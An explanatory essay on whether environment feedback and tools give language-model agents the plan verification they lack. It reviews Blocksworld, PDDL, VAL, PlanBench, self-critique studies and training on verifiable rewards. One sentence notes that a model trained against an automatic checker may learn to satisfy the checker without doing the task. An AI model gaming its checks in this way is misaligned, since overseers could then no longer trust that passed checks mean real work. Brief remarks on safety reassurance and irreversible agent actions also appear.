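# Whether environment feedback and tools give language-model agents the verification they lack

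## The claimed limit and the argument that feedback removes it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can only produce text by itself, so developers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out what it writes. The software runs the code, sends the search query or clicks the button, then gives the model the outcome as more text to continue from. Companies use such agents to write programs, operate computers and do parts of research. All of this work needs planning, meaning that many steps have to fit together to reach the goal.

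Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his research group argued that language models cannot plan. They said a model recalls plans that look right but cannot tell which ones are right. This offered some reassurance to anyone worried about AI systems pursuing harmful ends, because a system that plans badly would also fail at long harmful schemes. But an agent can also check its work against its environment, for example by running a program and seeing whether the tests pass. If the environment provides the check, the model's own inability to check may not matter much, in which case the claim is no longer reassuring.

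### Planning with three blocks

Blocksworld is planning researchers' stock example of what makes planning hard. It consists of a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block at a time. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A block is clear when nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it.

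| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; hand empty | holding X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on the table; X clear; hand empty | holding X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; hand empty | holding X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X; Y clear | X on Y; X clear; hand empty | holding X; Y clear |

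Suppose block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which makes two subgoals. If the planner starts with "A on B", it unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. It then has to take A off again to move B onto C. If it starts with "B on C", it picks up B and stacks it on C, which leaves A, the block that belongs at the top, at the bottom of a pile of three. Either way, completing one subgoal first blocks the other. A working plan interleaves the steps for both subgoals: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

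Gerald Sussman described this puzzle in the 1970s, when many planning programs could not find the six-step plan because they finished one subgoal before starting the next. A person quickly sees the answer with three blocks, but the search gets harder as blocks are added, because three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, five in 501, and ten in almost 59 million. Checking a proposed plan is far less work than finding one, because it only requires following that plan step by step.

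### PDDL and VAL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the notation in which researchers write such problems down. Drew McDermott and colleagues created it in 1998 for the International Planning Competition, where planning programs compete on common problems. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and the available actions, and the task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal. Putting down a block looks like this, with `?ob` standing for any block:

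```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?ob)
  :precondition (holding ?ob)
  :effect (and (on-table ?ob) (clear ?ob) (arm-empty)
               (not (holding ?ob))))
```

The description states everything needed to check a plan, so a program can do it without judging what is plausible. The usual program is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which was first built for the third planning competition and checked several thousand plans there. For a simple plan like the one above, VAL takes the actions in order from the starting state. If an action's preconditions hold in the current state, VAL removes the facts that the action makes false, adds the facts that it makes true, and moves on to the next action. A plan is valid if every action can be executed and the final state satisfies the goal.

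A plan can fail in two ways. A plan for the tower that starts with "pick up A" fails at the first step, because C is on A. A plan that only unstacks C and puts it down runs without error but does not build the tower. VAL can report what is wrong with a flawed plan and suggest how to fix it.

A verifier is anything that judges whether a candidate meets a stated requirement, and a sound verifier accepts only correct candidates. VAL is sound relative to the PDDL description. If the description omits that block C is too heavy for the hand, VAL will pass a plan the hand cannot carry out. Howey and colleagues, who were working on space operations, also note that real goals can be political, secretive or changeable, and that perhaps no planning language can express them.

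### The approximate-retrieval view

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, gives the fullest statement of the sceptical position. He describes what a language model does as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly the stored record that matches a query, a model rebuilds an answer word by word from the statistics of its training text, mixing material from many places. This mixing lets it write things that nobody has written before, but he argues that it also causes fabrications, since nothing in the process guarantees a correct result or even accurate recall.

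He does not deny that recall can produce right answers. He compares it to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates who heard it had to think, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has prepared. For him, reasoning differs from a good hunch because it includes the ability to establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. The claims about planning and checking are therefore nearly the same, since a system that could check its hunches would, by this standard, be close to reasoning.

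*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument from computation. A model spends a constant amount of time on each token. For some yes-or-no questions in logic, no procedure is guaranteed to finish, yet the model answers them as promptly as easy ones, so it cannot be working the answers out. This seems right about a model that replies immediately. The argument is much weaker against a model that first writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, because that model can spend more work on harder problems. *Position* objects in a footnote that such methods change the nature of the original prompt or training. Within months, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write out such steps before answering.

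### The results that supported it

The experimental case rested on *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark with 600 Blocksworld problems, a set of Logistics problems (trucks move packages within cities and planes move them between cities), and disguised versions of both. Software generates each problem in PDDL and translates it into English. The model replies in English, a parser translates the reply into formal actions, and a plan validator checks them. This removes a weakness of earlier evaluations, which relied on people to decide whether a plan looked reasonable.

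Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran OpenAI's models through problems of this kind. GPT-4, the best of them, produced valid plans about 12% of the time on average across the domains. The average covers a wide spread, as its scores on English-language prompts show:

| Domain | Valid plans, one worked example in the prompt | Valid plans, no example |
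|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 206 of 600 | 210 of 600 |
| Logistics | 28 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 26 of 600 | 1 of 600 |
| Blocksworld, random names | 12 of 600 | 0 of 600 |

The bottom two rows were the main evidence for the argument. In the version with misleading names, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". The plan for the three-block tower would open with "feast C from A". The problem's structure stays the same, and an ordinary planning program solves it as before. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the problems with the original names but almost none with the misleading ones. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes came from matching patterns in familiar words, since changing the names should not affect reasoning.

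The drop shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on the meanings of the words. It doesn't clearly show that GPT-4 wasn't reasoning, because people rely on meanings too. Fifty volunteers each tried one Blocksworld problem, and 39 produced a valid plan, but they saw only the version with ordinary names, so we don't know how much disguised names would have hurt them. The Logistics scores are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 failed on at least 86% of those problems even though the names were ordinary and the prompt described the actions.

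In the same study, fine-tuning GPT-3, meaning training it further on examples of the task, helped little. After training on 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their solutions, it solved 122 of the 600 problems. When the researchers relaxed the rules so that preconditions no longer mattered and no action could undo an earlier one, more of GPT-4's plans counted as correct. Interacting subgoals therefore explain part of the failure, but not all of it, because about 39% of the plans still missed the goal.

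These results are now out of date. In September 2024 the sceptics themselves reported, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld set and 52.8% of the one with misleading names. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has since found that a Gemini model working without tools slightly outperformed the competition's winning planners.

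### The argument in five premises

Better models are one way for the limit to disappear. The argument from feedback describes another, and it would apply even to GPT-4. It grants the sceptics what they say about the model and holds that the surrounding system makes up the difference:

1. Language models cannot reliably check their own plans.
2. Environments and tools deliver verdicts cheaply and independently of the model.
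3. An unreliable generator with a good verifier solves problems that the generator alone cannot.
4. So composite systems, in which a model works together with tools, checks, memory and a control loop, escape the limit.
5. So reassurance based on the limits of the model alone shrinks.

Premise 1 runs against the common intuition that a model that can't find a plan might still be able to check one, since checking is easier. Kambhampati answers that this difference in difficulty matters only to a system that actually carries out the checking procedure. If the model retrieves its verdict the same way it retrieves its plan, the verdict deserves no more trust than the plan. PlanBench offered some support for this. VAL checks a plan by working out the state after each action. When the PlanBench researchers gave GPT-4 a starting state and a list of actions, it reported the correct resulting state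 in 191 of 600 cases. When they asked it to judge whole plans and name the fault in the bad ones, it was right in 352 of 600. The group also tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where neighbouring points must get different colours. Kambhampati and colleagues report that self-critique made the results worse because the model failed to recognise correct colourings it had already produced.

The safety conclusion does not need premise 1, though. If today's models can check their own plans, the old limit has gone for a different reason, and there is still less reason to be reassured by it. Premise 1 matters for the narrower question of how much of an agent's success depends on its tools and how much the model could have managed alone.

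The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and nearly every word in it is open to dispute. A verdict is a signal of whether the requirement has been met, but much of what an agent sees is only a report of what happened. After "stack A on B", the agent learns that A is now on B. This is true and useful, but in the three-block problem the agent may have just blocked its own way. "Cheaply" is plausible for a test suite that already exists, but much less so when somebody has to build the check first. Code is the most favourable case, and Kambhampati accepts that an interpreter (a program that runs code line by line) can pinpoint syntax errors in a model's code, but he adds that this doesn't guarantee the code is correct.

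Premise 3 is the least controversial. A generator that is usually wrong can still be useful if something reliable picks out its correct answers, but it has to be right sometimes. When planning problems used misleading names, GPT-4 found so few valid plans that even a perfect verifier would have had little to pick from.

The step to the fourth statement could overreach, because the conclusion has to be established separately for each kind of task. A verifier removes the limit only for the requirement it tests, so a coding agent with a thorough test suite may escape the limit in programming but remain just as limited when it negotiates a contract.

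The clearest expression of premise 5's reassurance in these papers is a remark that Kambhampati calls tongue-in-cheek. He recalls that his group's results arrived at the height of anxiety about existential risk from AI, and that the group could not resist saying that anyone facing a rogue GPT-4 could stymie it with a simple planning problem. The group's serious comment on agents is nearly the opposite. Kambhampati and colleagues write that acting without the ability to plan is "a recipe for unpleasant consequences". Incompetence can be dangerous too, and easing one of these worries need not ease the other.

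### Acting and planning

The sceptics accept premise 3. Their own proposal, LLM-Modulo, depends on it, because a language model suggests plans and external critics accept or reject them. They also partly accept premise 2, since Kambhampati and colleagues list unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and simulators among the critics that such a system may use. When o1 appeared, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave it external verifiers as well, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*.

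Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating the ability to act as the ability to plan. A model can easily produce the text that makes surrounding software call a service or press a button, and early agent frameworks such as AutoGPT and LangChain rely on this. They argue that being able to trigger each action does not guarantee that the whole series of actions will bring about the desired state. For example, a hand that can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks can perform every action the three-block tower requires and still keep building the wrong pile.

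Kambhampati and colleagues looked at several published agents that did succeed, and they argue that the successes show less than claimed. Some of the tasks had only one subgoal, so there were no interactions between subgoals to handle. In others, a person judged the model's plans and kept prompting it until one was right. Some of the worlds were what they call forgiving or "ergodic", meaning roughly that an agent can undo a mistake and try again. Blocksworld is also like this, since the hand can reverse every move, and a clumsy agent with enough time will reach the goal as long as something tells it when to stop. In several cases a simulator served as an unacknowledged verifier, as in AlfWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores through text commands, and the video game Minecraft. On this reading, researchers credited the model with planning or self-correction when the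 simulator was rejecting the bad moves.

This is a fair point about who deserves the credit, but it does not count against the argument from feedback and, if anything, supports it. If a simulator can serve as the verifier without having been built for that purpose, at least some environments supply the missing check, as premise 2 asserts. Kambhampati wants to know whether the language model plans, but people affected by a deployed agent care more about what the model and its environment achieve together, and it matters little to them which part did the verifying.

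This reply does not answer two of the sceptics' points. First, as Kambhampati and colleagues remark, somebody has to write the simulator, so the verdicts may be easy to use but still take a lot of work to obtain. Second, an agent that relies on its environment gets its verdict after it has acted, whereas LLM-Modulo executes a plan only after its critics have checked and approved the whole plan. In a simulator the difference hardly matters, because the operator can reset the simulation and discard the failed attempt. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file learns that the step was a mistake too late to improve that plan.

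## Whether current models can plan and check plans unaided

The best early evidence for premise 1, that language models cannot reliably check their own plans, comes from the graph-colouring puzzles. Finding a colouring can take a lot of search, but checking one is very easy because it only requires comparing the colours of each pair of neighbouring points.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs with 10 to 17 points each. It coloured 16 of them correctly at the first attempt. The researchers then had GPT-4 check each colouring in a separate prompt and sent its criticisms back so it could try again, up to 15 times. With this self-critique, it finished with one correct colouring out of 100.

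The score fell because GPT-4 rejected correct answers when it checked them. It produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs. In 39 of those runs, it wrongly claimed that certain pairs of points were joined and had the same colour, then replaced the correct colouring with a wrong one. The fortieth colouring was kept only because it came in the last round, after the final check.

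Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, extended the experiment to Blocksworld and to the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 out of four numbers using arithmetic. They also gave GPT-4 candidates whose correctness they already knew and counted its two kinds of checking error:

| Task | Wrong candidates GPT-4 accepted | Correct candidates GPT-4 rejected | Solved at first attempt | Solved with self-critique |
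|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 | 213 of 1,029 | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 | 113 of 118 | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 | 24 of 155 | 40% | 55% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 2 of 397 | 100 of 103 | 4% | 0% |

A sound verifier can still be incomplete if it rejects some correct candidates. In graph colouring, GPT-4's problem was mostly incompleteness. It gave the right verdict on 362 of the 500 colourings, but a checker that rejected all of them would have been right about 382. In the Game of 24, GPT-4's verdict sometimes didn't follow from its own working. Of the expressions that equalled 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% but called only 79.1% correct.

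Ordinary Blocksworld is the exception. There GPT-4 caught about four-fifths of the wrong plans and accepted most of the right ones, and self-critique raised its score by 15 points. Feedback from VAL raised the score much further, to as high as 87%. So even the sceptics' data show that GPT-4 had some ability to check plans. It was a mediocre checker when the actions had ordinary names, and it rejected nearly every plan when the names were misleading.

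Jie Huang and colleagues studied general question answering instead of planning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues' summary in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), GPT-4 and Llama-2 both scored lower on school maths problems and common-sense questions after reviewing their own answers, in part because they changed right answers to wrong ones. Stronger models tended to lose less, and the size of the loss also depended on the prompt's wording.

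### Checking one action at a time

The wording of the checking instructions mattered a great deal. Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind specified exactly how the model should check. After Gemini 1.5 Pro had written a plan, they gave it the PDDL description of the domain and had it go through the actions in order. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, determine whether they held, and write down the resulting state. VAL follows the same procedure, but here the model carried it out in text. If the model's check rejected the plan, the model tried again with its failed plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. VAL scored the last plan but gave the model no feedback.

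In one run shown in the paper, the model worked through a plan for five blocks and stopped at the ninth step because the plan called for picking up a block that had another block on top of it. GPT-4 had often missed errors of this kind or reported them where there were none.

The researchers also ran the loop with a validator as the critic, which shows how well the model would have done if its checking had been perfect:

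| Problems | First plan | With self-critique | With the validator as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid (finding a way through rooms) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
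| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

When the model criticised each plan five times and took a majority vote, its score on the smallest Blocksworld problems rose to 89.3%. That is about two points below its score with the validator, a difference within the margin of error.

The row with misleading names is the most surprising, given GPT-4's earlier results. With voting, self-critique reached 37.8%, and using the validator did not improve on that. Both scores are low, seemingly because Gemini wrote too few valid plans, even with ten chances to revise. It could apparently tell whether a plan with misleading names was valid.

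The model's checking was weaker on larger problems. With up to seven blocks and no voting, self-critique fell 13 points short of the validator. Unlike GPT-4 in graph colouring, the model rarely rejected a correct plan, and its most common mistake was to accept a wrong one. This is the more dangerous mistake for an agent, because it will then carry out the wrong plan.

Differences in the instructions partly explain why the same kind of experiment produced such different results two years earlier. On problems with up to seven blocks, the full checking prompt, which included a domain description and an action-by-action procedure, raised the score from about 56% to almost 80%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed both and just asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning step by step, the score went from 56.1% to 57.5%, no clear gain. They also tested Gemini with the sceptics' critique template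 on problems written in English, with one worked example. Self-critique then moved the score from 18.5% to 19.2%, so under these conditions Gemini, like GPT-4, appeared useless as a critic.

People wrote the checking procedure and put it in the prompt, so Gemini did not have to devise it. Its result still undermines premise 1. Kambhampati expected models to check badly because he thought they would retrieve a verdict without carrying out the checking procedure. Given the procedure, Gemini carried it out well enough to come close to a validator on small problems.

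Results also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the small Blocksworld problems and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld and gained only modestly on Logistics. These conditions were favourable for any checker because, as Bohnet and colleagues point out, planning problems of this kind state their rules, so a model can test each action against a written precondition. Nobody can write out such preconditions for tasks like persuading a customer or choosing a research topic.

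### Planning without tools

Corrêa and colleagues went well beyond seven blocks, using Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks among eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain so that no model could have seen the solutions. Each model got one attempt per task, without tools or a separate round of self-critique. The classical planners (programs that search for a plan systematically) had 30 minutes per task.

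Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, against 234 for Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners. GPT-5 solved 205. The improvement is recent, since among earlier OpenAI models GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4 had failed this test almost completely in the sceptics' study. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. GPT-5's total fell by about a quarter to 152, DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1's fell to zero. Familiar words therefore still help all of these models, but they help the strongest one only slightly.

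There is another possible explanation for Gemini's small drop, which is that it saw through the disguise. Its written reasoning shows that it often did. It would work out from the rules alone that a puzzle was Sokoban, for example, and could then draw on whatever it had learned about Sokoban. This happened in four of the eight domains:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | Did Gemini recognise it? |
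|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

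Recognising the domains may have helped Gemini with some tasks, but it can't account for most of the 231 successes that remained. If it did, Gemini should have lost much more in the domains it didn't recognise. It lost 7 of 141 successes in those domains and 7 of 104 in the ones it recognised.

The table also shows that Gemini "rivals the best planners" only on average. Its lead comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats many times, and it solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu. In Blocksworld, it often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method always works and avoids interleaved subgoals, so a model that remembers it has less planning to do than the size of the problem suggests.

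A model still has to apply the method correctly. Gemini and the other leading models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and a single mistake about which block is clear would have made such a plan invalid. It is hard to see how a model could do this by recalling plans that look right. It must be tracking the state somehow, which is also most of what checking a plan requires.

Planning with these models takes far more computing resources than classical planning. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and Gemini used its entire allowance of about 65,000 reasoning tokens on some of the disguised tasks. When a PDDL description already exists, a planner is the better choice. The results matter more for the many tasks without one.

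These results also provide less evidence about checking than about planning. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check the plans, and they don't report how many of Gemini's 115 failures were invalid plans presented as correct. A classical planner that fails usually returns nothing, so its user knows that it has failed, but a language model can return a long, plausible plan with an error at step 140. Without VAL, the user would have had 360 answers and no way of knowing which 245 to trust unless the model could identify them, which the experiment didn't test.

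### How training can put the checking into the model

Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 probably comes from training aimed at problems that require reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes this kind of training. Developers often start by having the model imitate worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In training on verifiable rewards, a program assigns the reward by checking the answer, for instance against an answer key or with a set of tests.

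For planning problems, a simple version would work like this:

1. Software generates a problem, and the model writes many attempts at it, each with a long stretch of working before the plan.
2. VAL checks the plans. A valid plan earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0. Nobody grades the working.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward for that problem. It adjusts the model so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.
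4. The process repeats with new problems.

The training procedure favours checking plans, even though the model is never instructed to check them. Suppose the model happens to check its plan in 20 of 100 attempts. Half of those 20 succeed, compared with a tenth of the other 80, so the average reward is 0.18. The attempts with a check score 0.32 above that on average, and the others score 0.08 below it, so training makes checks more common. In the three-block problem, a check might be a line such as "but C is still on A", written just before the model would have picked up A.

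The developer can remove VAL after training, and the model keeps the habit. This changes what "unaided" means. Gemini had no verifier while it answered Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, but if its developers trained it this way, it learned to answer them from many verdicts that outside programs had given earlier. Premise 1 would then be less true because premises 2 and 3 are right. Easily obtained, independent verdicts would have improved an unreliable generator before anyone used it.

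A model trained this way is not guaranteed to check its plans correctly. The reward depends on the final plan, so a careless check gets the same reward as a careful one if the plan is valid, and the model may even learn to satisfy the checking program without doing the task. The method also needs tasks that a program can check. This requirement underlies what the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Success in Blocksworld is weak evidence that a habit of rereading plans carries over to a business negotiation, though it might.

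### What the training adds

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates an ability or brings out one that was already there. Kempt and Lavie take the first view. They argue that a model that writes out steps, tests them and revises them is reasoning, even if it lacks a person's understanding and even though its reasoning can fail in ways a person's would not. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), who proved that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems if it can write intermediate steps before answering. This counts further against the sceptics' constant-time argument, though it doesn't show that training gets a model to use the extra power.

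Yue and colleagues (2025) defended a more modest view, which drew several replies. They argued that the training mostly makes a model better at sampling answers it could already produce. A model that used to find a valid plan once in 50 attempts might come to find it nearly every time, without becoming able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a related idea using pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it. They identified between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step in the reasoning model's internal activity, then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to determine which kind of step was due and shifted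 the base model's activity in the matching direction.

The nudges shouldn't help much if the base model lacked the ability to take these steps. But for models trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three sets of maths problems, with nudges on only about 5–12% of the tokens. In the largest pair of models, the base model solved 69.5% of the school maths problems, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. Nudges in random directions made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

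This is good evidence about those models, but it isn't conclusive for the leading ones. The reasoning model still decided when and how to intervene, which may be a large part of reasoning well. The hybrid also closed less of the gap on harder problems. More importantly, the method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained by imitation and then reinforcement. If commercial models go through both stages, as Kempt and Lavie describe, QwQ-32B is the closer comparison. The low figures may mean that imitation teaches new kinds of step, although Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right nudges.

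Kambhampati's 2025 account still relies on retrieval. He says that training has given the model a better stock of reasoning traces, whose answers a verifier approved, and that the model now retrieves from these. His group does not appear to have published a reply to Corrêa and colleagues' latest results. The wider dispute continues, and *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, from February 2026, says that the planning capabilities of language models "remain contested" and cites the group's earlier finding that gains from step-by-step reasoning are brittle.

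The retrieval account has become hard to tell apart from its rivals. Changing the names should ruin a retrieval system's performance, as it did for GPT-4 but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini could still be retrieving a procedure, such as putting every block on the table first, and filling in the details of the new problem. But people also follow a known procedure in a new case when they do long division, and so does VAL when it checks a plan. If this counts as retrieval, then calling a model a retrieval system is no longer a reason to think it can't check its work.

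Whichever account is right, premise 1 is now false as a general claim about planning problems with clearly stated rules. If base models could always check plans but seldom did, the premise was too pessimistic from the start. If training added the ability, the premise was right about GPT-4 but is now outdated. The weaker claim that a model's approval of its own plan is no guarantee of correctness still holds.

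### What models still check badly

Programs still check reasoning better than models do when both can do the checking. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts a language model's reasoning into a form that software can test, with separate checks for constraints and calculations. When the researchers replaced these checks with audits by a language model, the results generally got worse. The decline was clearest in competition maths and planning, and became more apparent as problems needed longer chains of reasoning.

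A model that is good at checking plans can still be bad at working out which states and actions are possible. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that splits planning into eight tasks with 130 questions each. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), got 93.1% on validating plans when it reasoned step by step. It got 76.2% on working out the state after an action, which GPT-4 had managed about a third of the time on a different benchmark. But Qwen3.5-27B got only 56.9% on questions about which states an agent can reach, and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become possible.

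Reachability questions are harder than checking a plan because the model has to rule out every path through the possible states to show that something can never happen, while checking a plan only requires following one path. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the scores on following a path but helped little with reachability. Huang and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and none of the leading commercial models, so Gemini or GPT-5 may do better.

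The difference matters for an agent whose plan has just failed. A check like VAL's shows that this plan doesn't work but not whether another would, so the agent has no basis for deciding whether to keep trying, ask for help or give up. A step can also be possible now but make the goal unreachable. A model that is good at judging the first and poor at judging the second could approve each of its own moves on the way to a dead end.

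Huang and colleagues tested two ways of letting a program do the searching for Qwen3.5-27B. When they gave the model a complete and correct list of what was reachable, its score on the questions about states rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When they had it write its own program to produce the list, its score fell from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly in the code or made mistakes in the search. Across all eight tasks, its programs listed the possibilities correctly for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and it answered all 325 correctly.

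## What makes a signal a verifier

Huang and colleagues did part of Qwen3.5-27B's work by giving it reachability lists. VAL instead helps by judging an existing plan. Premise 2 is about verdicts, so only help like VAL's supports it.

### Verdicts, state feedback and solvers

A tool can return a verdict on a candidate. It can return state feedback, which reports what an action did or the current state of the environment. It can also solve the problem itself, as a calculator does with a sum or a classical planner does with a PDDL task.

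*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes a simulator that separates verdicts from state feedback. The agent can request a description of the current state without changing it. When it carries out an action, the simulator returns only an acknowledgement, which contains a small verdict that the action was possible. The agent submits when it believes it has reached the goal, and a hidden PDDL model checks whether it has. Because the episode is over by then, the agent has to judge from state feedback whether its plan works.

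State feedback becomes a verdict once something compares it with the goal. In Blocksworld, a program can do this by looking up each goal fact in the description of the state. If a language model makes the comparison, the verdict again depends on a model's judgement. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues do not count language models as verifiers, because earlier studies found them lenient and sensitive to framing. But a model that judges a plan still returns a verdict, so it seems more accurate to call it an unreliable verifier.

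A solver replaces the language model as the generator of answers. If a classical planner finds the plan, the language model has only described the problem, so the success is not evidence about whether checking can make up for an unreliable generator. The same program can be used as a solver or a verifier. In the Game of 24, Stechly and colleagues used SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program, to calculate the value of GPT-4's expression, which was then compared with 24. Although SymPy solved a sum, it was part of a verifier because its result was used to check GPT-4's answer and it never searched for an expression of its own.

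Kambhampati and colleagues prefer critics to solvers partly because critics are easier to combine. A budget critic and a timetable critic can both flag problems in the same travel plan. But a program that finds the cheapest trip and another that finds the fastest will return two different trips, which somebody then has to reconcile. The distinction between critics and solvers is less clear when a critic also suggests replacement steps, since it is then doing some of the solving.

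### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier accepts only candidates that meet the requirement, and a complete one accepts every candidate that does. Bertrand Meyer gives equivalent definitions in Communications of the ACM and points out that either property is easy to achieve without the other. A bank's fraud check is sound if it refuses every card payment, because no fraud gets through, and complete if it approves every payment, because no honest customer is turned away.

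It is harder to build a verifier that is both sound and complete. Rice's theorem shows that no program can be both for non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. This limit doesn't apply to VAL on simple plans, because VAL only has to follow a finite list of actions.

Both terms also depend on what someone has decided counts as correct. In Meyer's example, an analyser wrongly reports that some code is unreachable, meaning the program can never run it. If the tool warns programmers about bad style, this mistake is a false alarm and makes the tool incomplete, but if the tool deletes unreachable code, the same mistake removes code the program needs and makes the tool unsound.

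Few checks are reliable both when they pass a program and when they flag one, so an agent needs to know which result it can trust. A University of Washington course distinguishes verification from linting on this basis. In verification, a pass reliably means the program is right, while an alarm means only that it might be wrong. In linting, an alarm is reliable but a pass is not. A type checker, which makes sure that each operation in a program gets the right kind of data, is a form of verification. Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens, says that a well-typed program will have no type errors when it runs. Tests are more like linting, because a failed test reveals a fault, provided the test itself is correct, but a program that passes may still have other faults. Tests are therefore more useful for finding what to fix next than for deciding when to stop.

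A low rate of false acceptances doesn't guarantee that acceptances are trustworthy. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted few wrong answers, but 25 of the 30 colourings it approved were wrong. An approved colouring was less likely to be correct than one picked at random from the whole set (17% against 24%). In ordinary Blocksworld, 67% of the plans it approved were valid (131 of 195), compared with 31% of the whole set, so its approval was informative there, though hardly reliable enough to act on if mistakes would be serious.

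### Wei's verifier's law

Soundness and completeness don't settle whether a check is useful in practice. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a system can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
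5. Graded reward: the check can rank several solutions to one problem.

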